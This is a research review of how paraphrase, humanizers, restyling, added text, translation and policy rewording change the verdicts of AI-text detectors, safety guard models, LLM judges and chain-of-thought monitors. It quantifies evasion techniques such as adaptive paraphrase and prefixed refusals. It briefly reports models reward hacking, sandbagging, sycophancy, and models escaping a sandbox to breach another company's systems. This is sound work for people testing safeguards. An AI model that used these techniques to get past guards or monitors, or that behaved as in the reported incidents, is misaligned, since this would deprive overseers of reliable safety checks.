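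DIPPER may leave its own signature on a text instead of removing the generator's. That would explain why detection improved most on the texts that had looked least machine-like. RAID includes output from older models that sample words quite randomly, and DIPPER probably made this text more regular. Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.430 on one of these models, MPT, against 1.000 on ChatGPT. That gap is about three times the largest drop that any alteration caused in Binoculars' AUROC, so a detector's benchmark score may depend more on which models wrote the text than on whether it was paraphrased.

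### Synonyms and translation

Synonym substitution lowered Binoculars' detection rate far more than paraphrasing with DIPPER did. Machine text consists largely of high-probability words, so replacing them with less likely synonyms removes much of what the detector measures. On average, substitution moved machine texts 74% of the way from the typical machine score to the typical human score. Human texts moved in the same direction but less than half as far, because they contained fewer high-probability words.

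The trained classifiers' AUROC fell much less, by 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for the RoBERTa model. At 1% FPR, however, RADAR lost a third of its detections and the RoBERTa model lost about a quarter. Both also detected fewer texts to begin with. Binoculars caught 30% of the texts after synonym substitution, which is still more than RADAR caught when the texts were unaltered.

DetectRL also contains texts translated into another language and back. The translation reduced Binoculars from 73% to 9%, the strongest version of Fast-DetectGPT from 65% to 7%, and log-likelihood from 42% to 1%, while RADAR rose from 41% to 43%. Shill and Nandi argue that only paraphrase designed to evade detectors still defeats them. Their own translation results contradict this, since the translation wasn't designed for that. It is safer to conclude only that DIPPER no longer works well.

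### Altering the human texts too

Most studies alter the machine texts and compare them with untouched human ones. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers, translators and formatting tools. Shill and Nandi therefore calculated AUROC in two ways:

one-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.85 on unaltered text. This rose to 0.93 when DIPPER paraphrased only the machine texts (the one-sided test), but fell to 0.81 when it paraphrased both the human and machine texts (the two-sided test). The one-sided gain came from comparing paraphrased text with unparaphrased text, a difference unrelated to who wrote the original. Across both collections, AUROC rose in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration under the one-sided test. None showed a significant rise under the two-sided test.

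The two-sided test also included human texts paraphrased by DIPPER. With the threshold still set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Shill and Nandi call these false accusations, which is debatable because a machine chose the final wording.

Another alteration, inserting zero-width characters, clearly leaves a human-written essay human-written, because the characters are invisible. On RAID, log-likelihood flagged 98% of human texts containing these characters, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered human and machine texts more accurately when built on Falcon-7B than on GPT-Neo, but the Falcon-7B version flagged 99.9% of the human texts with invisible characters, against 2% for the GPT-Neo version. Operators can avoid this error by stripping out the characters before scoring.

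Short texts can cause false accusations even without paraphrasing. On texts cut to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. At that rate, a teacher using RADAR on short exam answers would accuse most of the students who wrote their own. Binoculars was stable at every length tested. Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate stayed at 1%, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%.

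### When AI rewrites a person's text

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the origin of a text from the origin of its wording. They started with 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open language models wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. The researchers then measured how often detectors flagged each version at a 1% false positive rate.

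| Detector | AI text | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Having a model rewrite its own text barely makes it harder for these detectors to catch. They mostly miss human text that a model has rewritten, even though a machine chose that wording too. The models changed human texts more than their own, which may explain part of the difference, so the experiment can't show how much is due to the text's origin alone.

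Binoculars flagged 15% of AI-rewritten human texts in Perrone and Romano's study and 14% of DIPPER-paraphrased human texts in Shill and Nandi's. Perrone and Romano count the flagged texts as correct detections and the rest as misses, whereas Shill and Nandi count the flagged texts as false accusations. The first interpretation suits a school that forbids any AI wording, and the second suits one that lets students polish their own drafts with AI.

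Newer models may be harder still for detectors that measure predictability. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had language models rewrite passages by US federal agencies in a deliberately stereotyped AI style, with stock connectives, abstract nouns and sentences of even length. When two recent models rewrote 38 passages from 2026, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so both detectors usually scored the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. The researchers don't know why. They ruled out line breaks, but differences in length might play a part.

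They then passed the rewrites of all 92 passages through an open humanizer, a model that rewords AI text to make it look human. This made the text easier to detect for Binoculars, whose AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65, and for Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.69. It made the text harder to detect for Jev, a general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities. When the researchers asked Jev who had produced each text, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 after humanizing. Jev was still the best detector in this test, but it rated 24% of the human originals as more likely than not to be AI text. All the passages were in a single genre, official American prose.

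### Paraphrase aimed at detectors

In the experiments so far, nobody chose the paraphrase by looking at a detector's score. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, tested adaptive paraphrase on 14,656 machine texts and four detectors. At 1% FPR the detectors caught an average of 45.0% of the texts unaltered and 28.4% after ordinary paraphrase by a language model. After paraphrase by a model trained to lower detectors' scores, they caught 2.4%. (Shill and Nandi quote 0.1% for this result, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.)

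The effect carried over to two detectors not used in training. Binoculars fell from 36.7% to 0.2%, and MAGE, a trained classifier and the strongest of the four, fell from 84.3% to 8.9%. Ordinary paraphrase alone cut Binoculars to 15.8%, a much larger loss than DIPPER caused in Shill and Nandi's test. The comparison is loose because Ranganath and Ramesh used a different paraphraser and ran Binoculars on smaller language models, but the larger loss is another reason not to extend the mild DIPPER results to paraphrase in general.

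The trained paraphraser preserved meaning poorly. Ranganath and Ramesh automatically tested whether the original and the paraphrase each imply the other, scoring each pair from 0 to 1. Ordinary paraphrases averaged 0.967, and the trained paraphraser's averaged 0.316. A language model that rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 5 gave them averages of 4.1 and 2.6, respectively. The usual similarity score, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts, fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

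Rewriting can also break malware, which makes it harmless. But a garbled machine-written essay is still machine-written, so a detector that passes it is still wrong, even though the essay may be useless to the person who wanted it. Another adaptive method in the same comparison kept the meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrase did, with a score of 0.965. Its average detection rate was 21.7%, modestly below the 28.4% for ordinary paraphrase, so the most extreme evasion in this study came at the expense of meaning.

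*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested detectors on machine texts that had been paraphrased three times, without adapting the paraphrases to a detector. RADAR's AUROC was 0.79 on the unparaphrased machine texts and 0.80 after three rounds, while that of Binoculars fell from 0.58 to 0.43. These results are milder than the paper's claim that detectors fail catastrophically. Detection was poor from the start because the texts were so short. At a 1% false-positive rate, RADAR caught 6% of the unparaphrased machine texts and Binoculars 3%. RADAR's ranking survived repeated paraphrase, but the experiment can't show how a detector that works well would fare.

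### Commercial detectors and humanizers

Companies now sell humanizers. In a small early test, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, ran 201 machine texts through one called GPTinf. They measured F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of machine texts caught. F1 fell from 0.750 to 0.553 for Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, and from 0.759 to 0.659 for a RoBERTa classifier, so the classifier again held up better.

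Commercial detectors are much more accurate than most research models on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from RAID or on texts written by recent language models. GPTZero has improved a great deal since 2023, when it caught 13.9% of GPT2-XL's output.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both missed at least 96% of AI-revised and AI-written abstracts after a humanizer called Undetectable AI had reworded them. Karr and colleagues started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each, two by revising the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Before humanizing, Pangram missed between 14% and 19% of these versions, depending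 on the period the original abstracts came from, and GPTZero missed between 38% and 44%. Most of the misses were revisions; Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the new abstracts. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still reported the science correctly.

These rates may change over time or not hold for other texts. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the humanizer. Undetectable AI had the lowest average, although almost all of its output had got past Pangram and GPTZero in the test by Karr and colleagues. The two tests used different texts and sets of detectors, so they can't show whether detectors had caught up with the product. Even so, it would be unwise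 to choose a detector or humanizer on the basis of a single test.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the humanized texts kept their facts. Of the documents that contained a number, a date, or the name of a person or organisation, between 11% and 58% had at least one of these details changed or missing afterwards, depending on the tool. The leaderboard had only about 20 suitable documents, so the figure for any one tool is rough. The tool with the highest evasion score changed or lost details in the most documents, 11 of 19. But the tool with the second-highest score did so in only 4 of 19, and across all the tools there was no reliable relation between evading detectors and losing facts. Loss of meaning therefore doesn't explain commercial evasion as well as it explains the StealthRL result.

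The test by Karr and colleagues also bears on whether detectors wrongly flag honest authors. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013–2015, before ChatGPT existed. Among originals from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The rates differed widely between fields, with Pangram flagging 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues note that long and academic words are associated with higher scores, and they warn institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. But neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–2015, so the field's ordinary style can't fully explain the recent flags. Many of the flagged authors had probably used AI, though nobody knows how many.

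The detectors flagged people most often when they used AI without hiding it. When Gemini improved the prose of existing human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for a general rewrite, so these edits probably went further than correcting grammar. Even so, an abstract that a person wrote and AI polished was many times more likely to be flagged than one that AI wrote entirely and the person then ran through the humanizer.

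## Do AI safety classifiers change their verdicts when only wording changes?

Some classifiers change their verdicts when only the wording changes, but the most stable guard models and judges change no more verdicts after a rewording than when given the same input twice. The least stable passed about a fifth of the harmful replies they had caught once researchers put a fixed piece of text before those replies. Stability depends on the model, its instructions and whether researchers reworded the reply being judged, the user's request or the written safety policy. The results for replies bear most directly on evasion, because an attacker can seldom reword the policy.

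### What guard models and judges read

An input guard reads a user's message before a language model answers it. An output guard reads both the message and the answer but, as Pinneri and Louizos note, is usually instructed to rate only the answer. A polite refusal should therefore count as safe, no matter how dangerous the question was. Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, can do both jobs, and needs no grading instructions because it learned what to flag during training. Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy along with the text.

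An LLM judge is usually a general-purpose model, so its prompt has to include the grading rules as well as the request and the reply. Anyone can therefore change the rules without training a new model, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes the popularity of judges to this flexibility.

An AI agent acts by calling tools, for instance to send an email or move money, and a guard can check each call before it runs. Besides the user's request, the guard's input includes the proposed call and a record of what the agent has done so far. If the record already shows that the call is dangerous, rewording the request may not change the guard's verdict.

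### Paraphrased replies

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and had a small language model write the replies and paraphrase them. They used the guard's original safety score to group the replies as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above). The table shows the share of replies in each group for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

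| Guard | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

The high flip rates in the last column probably rest on few replies. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the group sizes, but 35.71% could be 5 of 14, 53.12% could be 17 of 32, and 50%, 60% and 75% could be as few as 1 of 2, 3 of 5 and 3 of 4, though larger multiples would give the same percentages. By contrast, a rate as low as 0.06% requires more than 1,500 replies, so at least one of the confidently safe groups was large. The paper's average flip rates don't reflect this imbalance because they give the three groups equal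 weight. Llama Guard 3 8B's average of 44.5%, for example, is the plain mean of 50%, 83.33% and 0.25%, but the share of all replies that flipped was probably far lower.

Part of the contrast between the groups may be regression to the mean. If a guard scores nearly every reply as safe, a low score is unusual, and almost any rewording will tend to move it back towards the usual range. The groups are also based on the guard's own scores rather than human labels, so some flips from "unsafe" to "safe" may have corrected false alarms.

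Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close enough in meaning. Requiring the model to be more confident raised this above 90% but discarded most of the genuine paraphrases. In one of the paper's examples, changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score is defensible.

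The evidence from refusals is better, because people wrote and checked those rewordings by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of 19 reworded refusals an average safety score above 0.95. But after at least one prompt, 14 of them scored more than 0.79 away from the original refusal, which is enough to change the verdict. The guard was evidently reacting to combinations of prompt and wording, although a refusal is harmless after any prompt.

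When the researchers rewrote replies in an unusual style (Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama or pirate talk), the guards changed their verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" on 6% to 49% of the replies they had confidently rated safe, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. These changes were false alarms where the reply really was harmless.

### Harmful replies in another style

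A classifier's misses matter more for evasion. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured them using 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies labelled by people. A language model rewrote each reply as bullet points, a news report or a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed what people considered harmful. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful replies each classifier missed.

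| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Rewriting text as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%, while rewriting it as bullet points made almost no difference to any classifier. The three classifiers that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones: the HarmBench classifier's fell from 11 to 7, ShieldGemma's from 5 to 2 and WildGuard's from 6 to 3. The narrative style therefore seems to have made them less likely to flag both harmful and harmless text, much as a higher threshold would. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 9.

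With only 50 harmful replies, the smaller changes are uncertain. WildGuard's misses rose by five, and even if no verdict moved the other way, chance would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. The increases of 10 and 12 for the other two classifiers are harder to attribute to chance.

*Judge Reliability Harness* tested four general-purpose models as judges and found them mostly accurate on paraphrased replies from two safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, changes to blank lines, spacing and indentation lowered average accuracy more than paraphrasing did. But each test used only ten replies, so a single verdict changes accuracy by ten percentage points. The tests also count errors that a judge would have made on the original reply.

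### Text added around an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues added their fixed text to 600 unchanged replies, half harmful and half refusals. The table shows how many correct "unsafe" verdicts on the harmful replies became "safe". For additions that only set a tone, such as a disclaimer, it reports the result for the most effective one for each judge.

| Judge or guard | Refusal placed first | Claimed educational purpose | Most effective tone-only text | Noise floor |
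|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The two largest figures represent 58 of 291 replies and 34 of 277, so they don't depend on a handful of cases. The models have different weaknesses. The refusal that misled GPT-4o-mini had less than half as much effect on Llama Guard 4, and the educational claim that misled Llama Guard 4 hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. No addition, even to a refusal, changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which is within its noise.

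The grading prompt affected the flip rate as much as the choice of model did. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 19.9% with the general prompt to 1.7% with a stricter one that told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and grade only actionable harmful content. The general prompt had already told it to judge content rather than tone and warned that a reply might begin with a refusal and then comply, but this was evidently not enough. The two prompts also differ in length and layout, so the experiment can't show which difference lowered the rate.

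Running the judge again doesn't solve the problem. With a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o-mini still changed its verdict on 18.2% of the replies. Llama Guard 4 gave the same wrong verdict on all three runs for 11.9% of the replies, almost as many as the 12.3% it got wrong on a single run.

Both models were more reliable on some kinds of harm than others. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 46% of the disinformation replies after the added refusal, but on none of the 17 replies about malware and hacking. Llama Guard 4 also changed no verdicts on malware and hacking after the educational claim, but changed about a third in two other categories. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful content is easier to recognise when it looks like code, whereas an extra sentence blends into prose. The categories are small, so these differences are tentative.

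Additions that make a claim have the largest effects. Additions that only set a tone changed an average of 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and 0.6% or less of the other language models'. Even when the added text made a claim, a new "safe" verdict was wrong, because all the harmful content was still there. An author checked 100 changed verdicts by hand and confirmed that 90 were the judge's errors. In the other 10, the benchmark had mislabelled a harmful reply as a refusal.

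Added text can also correct mistakes. With a closing warning added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed, and it still caught all the ones it had caught before.

Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized models to judge replies from four much older models. About 60% of those replies break off mid-sentence. The results therefore apply to these judges and these replies, and may not hold for the strongest current models.

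Even harmless reference material can change a guard's verdict. Many chatbots look up documents and insert them next to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed an average of 10.9% of verdicts on the requests, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged replies, an average of 8.4% of verdicts changed.

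Adding a single passage caused most of the verdict changes, so length alone can't explain them. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five guards on requests, changing 24% of its verdicts, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies. The passages add new information, so this experiment measures sensitivity to context more than to wording. It does show that a guard's stability on one task is a poor guide to its stability on another.

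### Reworded and translated requests

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) changed only the wording of the user's request and kept the agent's earlier actions, the proposed tool call and the correct label the same. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps by AI agents from 58 different requests, and 352 of the steps are unsafe. They reworded each request in English in six ways, including a terse version, a long polite one and one with typos, and translated it into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

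The study tested 19 safety classifiers, or guards, and measured how often each one's verdict changed when only the spaces in the request were altered. The table gives this noise floor for some of the guards, and how many percentage points rewording and translation added to it on average.

| Guard | Kind | Noise floor | Added by English rewording | Added by translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | general model | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
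| Claude Sonnet 5 | general model | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | general model | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Safiron | built for agents | 0.4% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| TS-Guard | built for agents | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentDoG | built for agents | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent | built for agents | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

English rewording raised the share of changed verdicts by at most 1.4 points for any general model. Noise had a much larger effect on some guards. For example, gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces changed, and rewording added 0.6 points to that. English rewording also rarely caused guards to miss more unsafe steps. The only clear drop in detection was 1.3 points, for gpt-oss-120b on the terse requests.

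Translation had a larger effect, particularly into Swahili and Amharic, which have less training data. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts on the Swahili requests, 10.5 percentage points above its noise floor. The guards built for agents were the most sensitive group on average, though Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small general model, was more sensitive to translation than two of them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that the specialised guards' documented training data, prompts and benchmarks are in English.

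Translation can improve a classifier's verdicts or make them worse. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English, and translation lowered that rate by 4 to 8 points without clearly reducing the share of unsafe steps it caught. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe steps in English, but its rate was 7.4 points lower in Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended instead to block more harmless steps after translation.

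The changes also varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps on a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, but 92% when the request was in Turkish. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because there are only 58 requests and a few of them can strongly affect the averages.

When the researchers removed the request altogether, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so the record of the agent's actions must have been enough for it to decide. This explains its perfect stability. It also makes the model hard to mislead through the request, but it means the benchmark can't show how well the model would do where the request matters. For example, whether a bank transfer is safe may depend on whether the user asked for it.

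### Reworded policies

Weng and colleagues kept the agent's behaviour fixed and reworded the policy, a list of six kinds of unsafe conduct. They changed sentence structure, swapped in synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. For instance, a rule against sharing private data without permission might begin with the cases where sharing is allowed. The table shows the excess flip rate, in percentage points above each judge's noise floor.

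| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three together | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 9.1%, DeepSeek's figure when exceptions were moved, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. Gemini also often gave answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. Counting those as flips raises its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points. All four smaller judges still had excess flips on cases where human labels under a strict and a lenient standard agreed, so hard cases don't explain the effect.

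A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test perfectly, so Weng and colleagues added a control in which the verdict should change. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one on the same subjects, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", which shows that the judges were using the policy.

*LPG* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted only the rules an unsafe item had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B switched its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, did so in only 36%. Such a guard could appear very stable under rewording because it responds too little to the policy's content.

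GPT-5.6-sol, the frontier model in Weng and colleagues' test, had no excess flips above its 6.3% noise floor and still responded strongly to the lenient policy, changing 59% of its verdicts. They class it as "fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips were on clear cases where the policy's meaning hadn't changed. But that share includes flips that would have happened on a rerun. Since the model had no excess flips, the 31% is evidence of noise, not of sensitivity to wording.

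The smaller judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two of them, fewer than a fifth of the cases that flipped either judge flipped both. Their ranking by sensitivity to rewording also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second, differently structured one. An operator therefore can't rely on a published ranking and has to test the combination of model, prompt and policy it uses.

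### Fixed changes and chosen ones

Nearly all of these rewordings were incidental or fixed in advance, and nobody searched for wording that a particular guard would allow. Adaptive rewriting could therefore change verdicts more often than the flip rates measured here.

Evasion rates would rise even if an attacker could only choose among fixed additions to a reply. Zhou and colleagues tried six such additions on harmful replies. Of the replies that Llama Guard 4 had caught, the most effective addition got 12.3% past it. An attacker who could try all six would get between 12.3% and 28.2% past. The upper figure is the sum of the six separate rates, which assumes that each addition works on different replies. For GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt, the same calculation gives a range of 19.9% to 30.9%.

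Classifiers that do well on restyled text may still fail on text meant to mislead them. WildGuard missed 1 of 50 harmful replies in the original test by Eiras and colleagues, but missed all 50 when harmless text surrounded them. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 with or without the added text, although it had lost the most accuracy on stories. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did little better than chance at matching human labels on replies that models had produced under attack. Attacks can distort replies in ways that ordinary paraphrasing doesn't.

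In the StealthRL experiment on AI-text detection, a paraphraser trained against detectors reduced detection far more than ordinary paraphrasing did, but it often lost the original meaning. Detection by safety guards might not drop as much, because a harmful reply that lost its meaning might also lose what made it dangerous.

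## Are monitors that read a model's reasoning sensitive to its wording?

Some monitors are sensitive to wording, but the evidence is thin because few researchers have reworded a model's reasoning and checked whether a monitor still catches the same behaviour. In one test, rewording hardly affected the detection of most kinds of behaviour, but detection of sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to its user, fell almost to chance. In another, the monitor still flagged every reworded case, but there were only eight. A model may also leave the real reason for an answer out of its reasoning, and researchers know more about this weakness.

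### Why developers monitor reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought may contain signs of misbehaviour that its answer lacks. Training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and not for how its reasoning looks, so the reasoning is under less pressure to appear harmless. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a test.

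On hard tasks, a model may also have to write out some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the written reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable, since a model could stop doing so and still complete the task.

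Neither point guarantees that a monitor will detect harmful behavior. The text may contain the reasoning a task requires but not the part that reveals a harmful aim, and some harmful acts take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, because reasoning could become harder to read through more reinforcement learning, training on the reasoning itself, indirect pressure from training on outputs, or new model designs that reason in numbers instead of words. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the list.

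A recent incident shows why developers are interested in chain-of-thought monitoring despite these doubts. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have detected the activity, and announced more chain-of-thought monitoring. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis which found that such a monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but detecting a known incident in hindsight is easier than detecting an unknown one without too many false alarms.

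### How much the reasoning reveals

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. They are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected what the model did.
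- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the solution the model used.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can verify separately, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

OpenAI scored monitors with a measure called G-mean²:

G-mean² = (share of target cases flagged) × (share of other cases passed)

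A monitor that catches 80% of the target cases and correctly passes 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done also helped. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the answers and not the reasoning behind them, so the reasoning was more informative than the answers.

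Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a set of tests for sycophancy. Yan and colleagues later ran four general-purpose models as monitors on some of OpenAI's intervention tests, and reported G-mean² multiplied by 100. The four models scored between 15 and 27 on one Scruples test, and between 39 and 99.5 on a test with science questions. Yan and colleagues' own monitor, OwlSight, scored 60 on the same Scruples test, so the reasoning contained evidence that the other monitors missed. OwlSight's training included examples of sycophancy, which may have helped.

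In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step the person would need to reach the same answer. For example, a complete explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English.

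Emmons and colleagues graded five models on hard problems in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. They counted only correct answers, because a confused model can write poor reasoning without hiding anything. Average legibility was between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. These scores describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say that the measures can't replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor. High scores also don't show that a monitor would still work if the reasoning were reworded, since a person might understand two versions equally well while a monitor flags only one.

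### Rewording the description of what to look for

Yan and colleagues trained OwlSight, a small language model, to read a description of a behaviour and a model's reasoning, and to estimate the probability that the description applies. The description can be specific, such as whether an insider's claim that answer B is correct moved the model towards B, or broad, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure. Changing the description is like rewording a judge's policy.

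Yan and colleagues took 973 cases and gave OwlSight two descriptions for each, one that applied to the reasoning (O⁺) and one that didn't (O⁻). They then calculated concordance, the share of pairs in which the description that applied got the higher score s:

C = P[s(O⁺) > s(O⁻)]

Rewording the descriptions left concordance unchanged for three of the five kinds of behaviour. The largest change was for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), where concordance fell from 0.950 to 0.920, a net loss of 6 pairs out of 200.

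This is weak evidence of stability because the rewording was slight, with only three fixed substitutions, such as "Applied if" for "Applied when". When Weng and colleagues restructured whole sentences of a safety policy, some judges' verdicts changed. OwlSight might pass a test like that, but nobody has published one for it.

Like AUROC, concordance measures ranking, not verdicts. For sabotage, OwlSight ranked 99.1% of the original pairs correctly, yet it gave the descriptions that did not apply an average score of 0.831. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have wrongly flagged at least 66% of them. A rewording could change many verdicts without changing which description in each pair scores higher.

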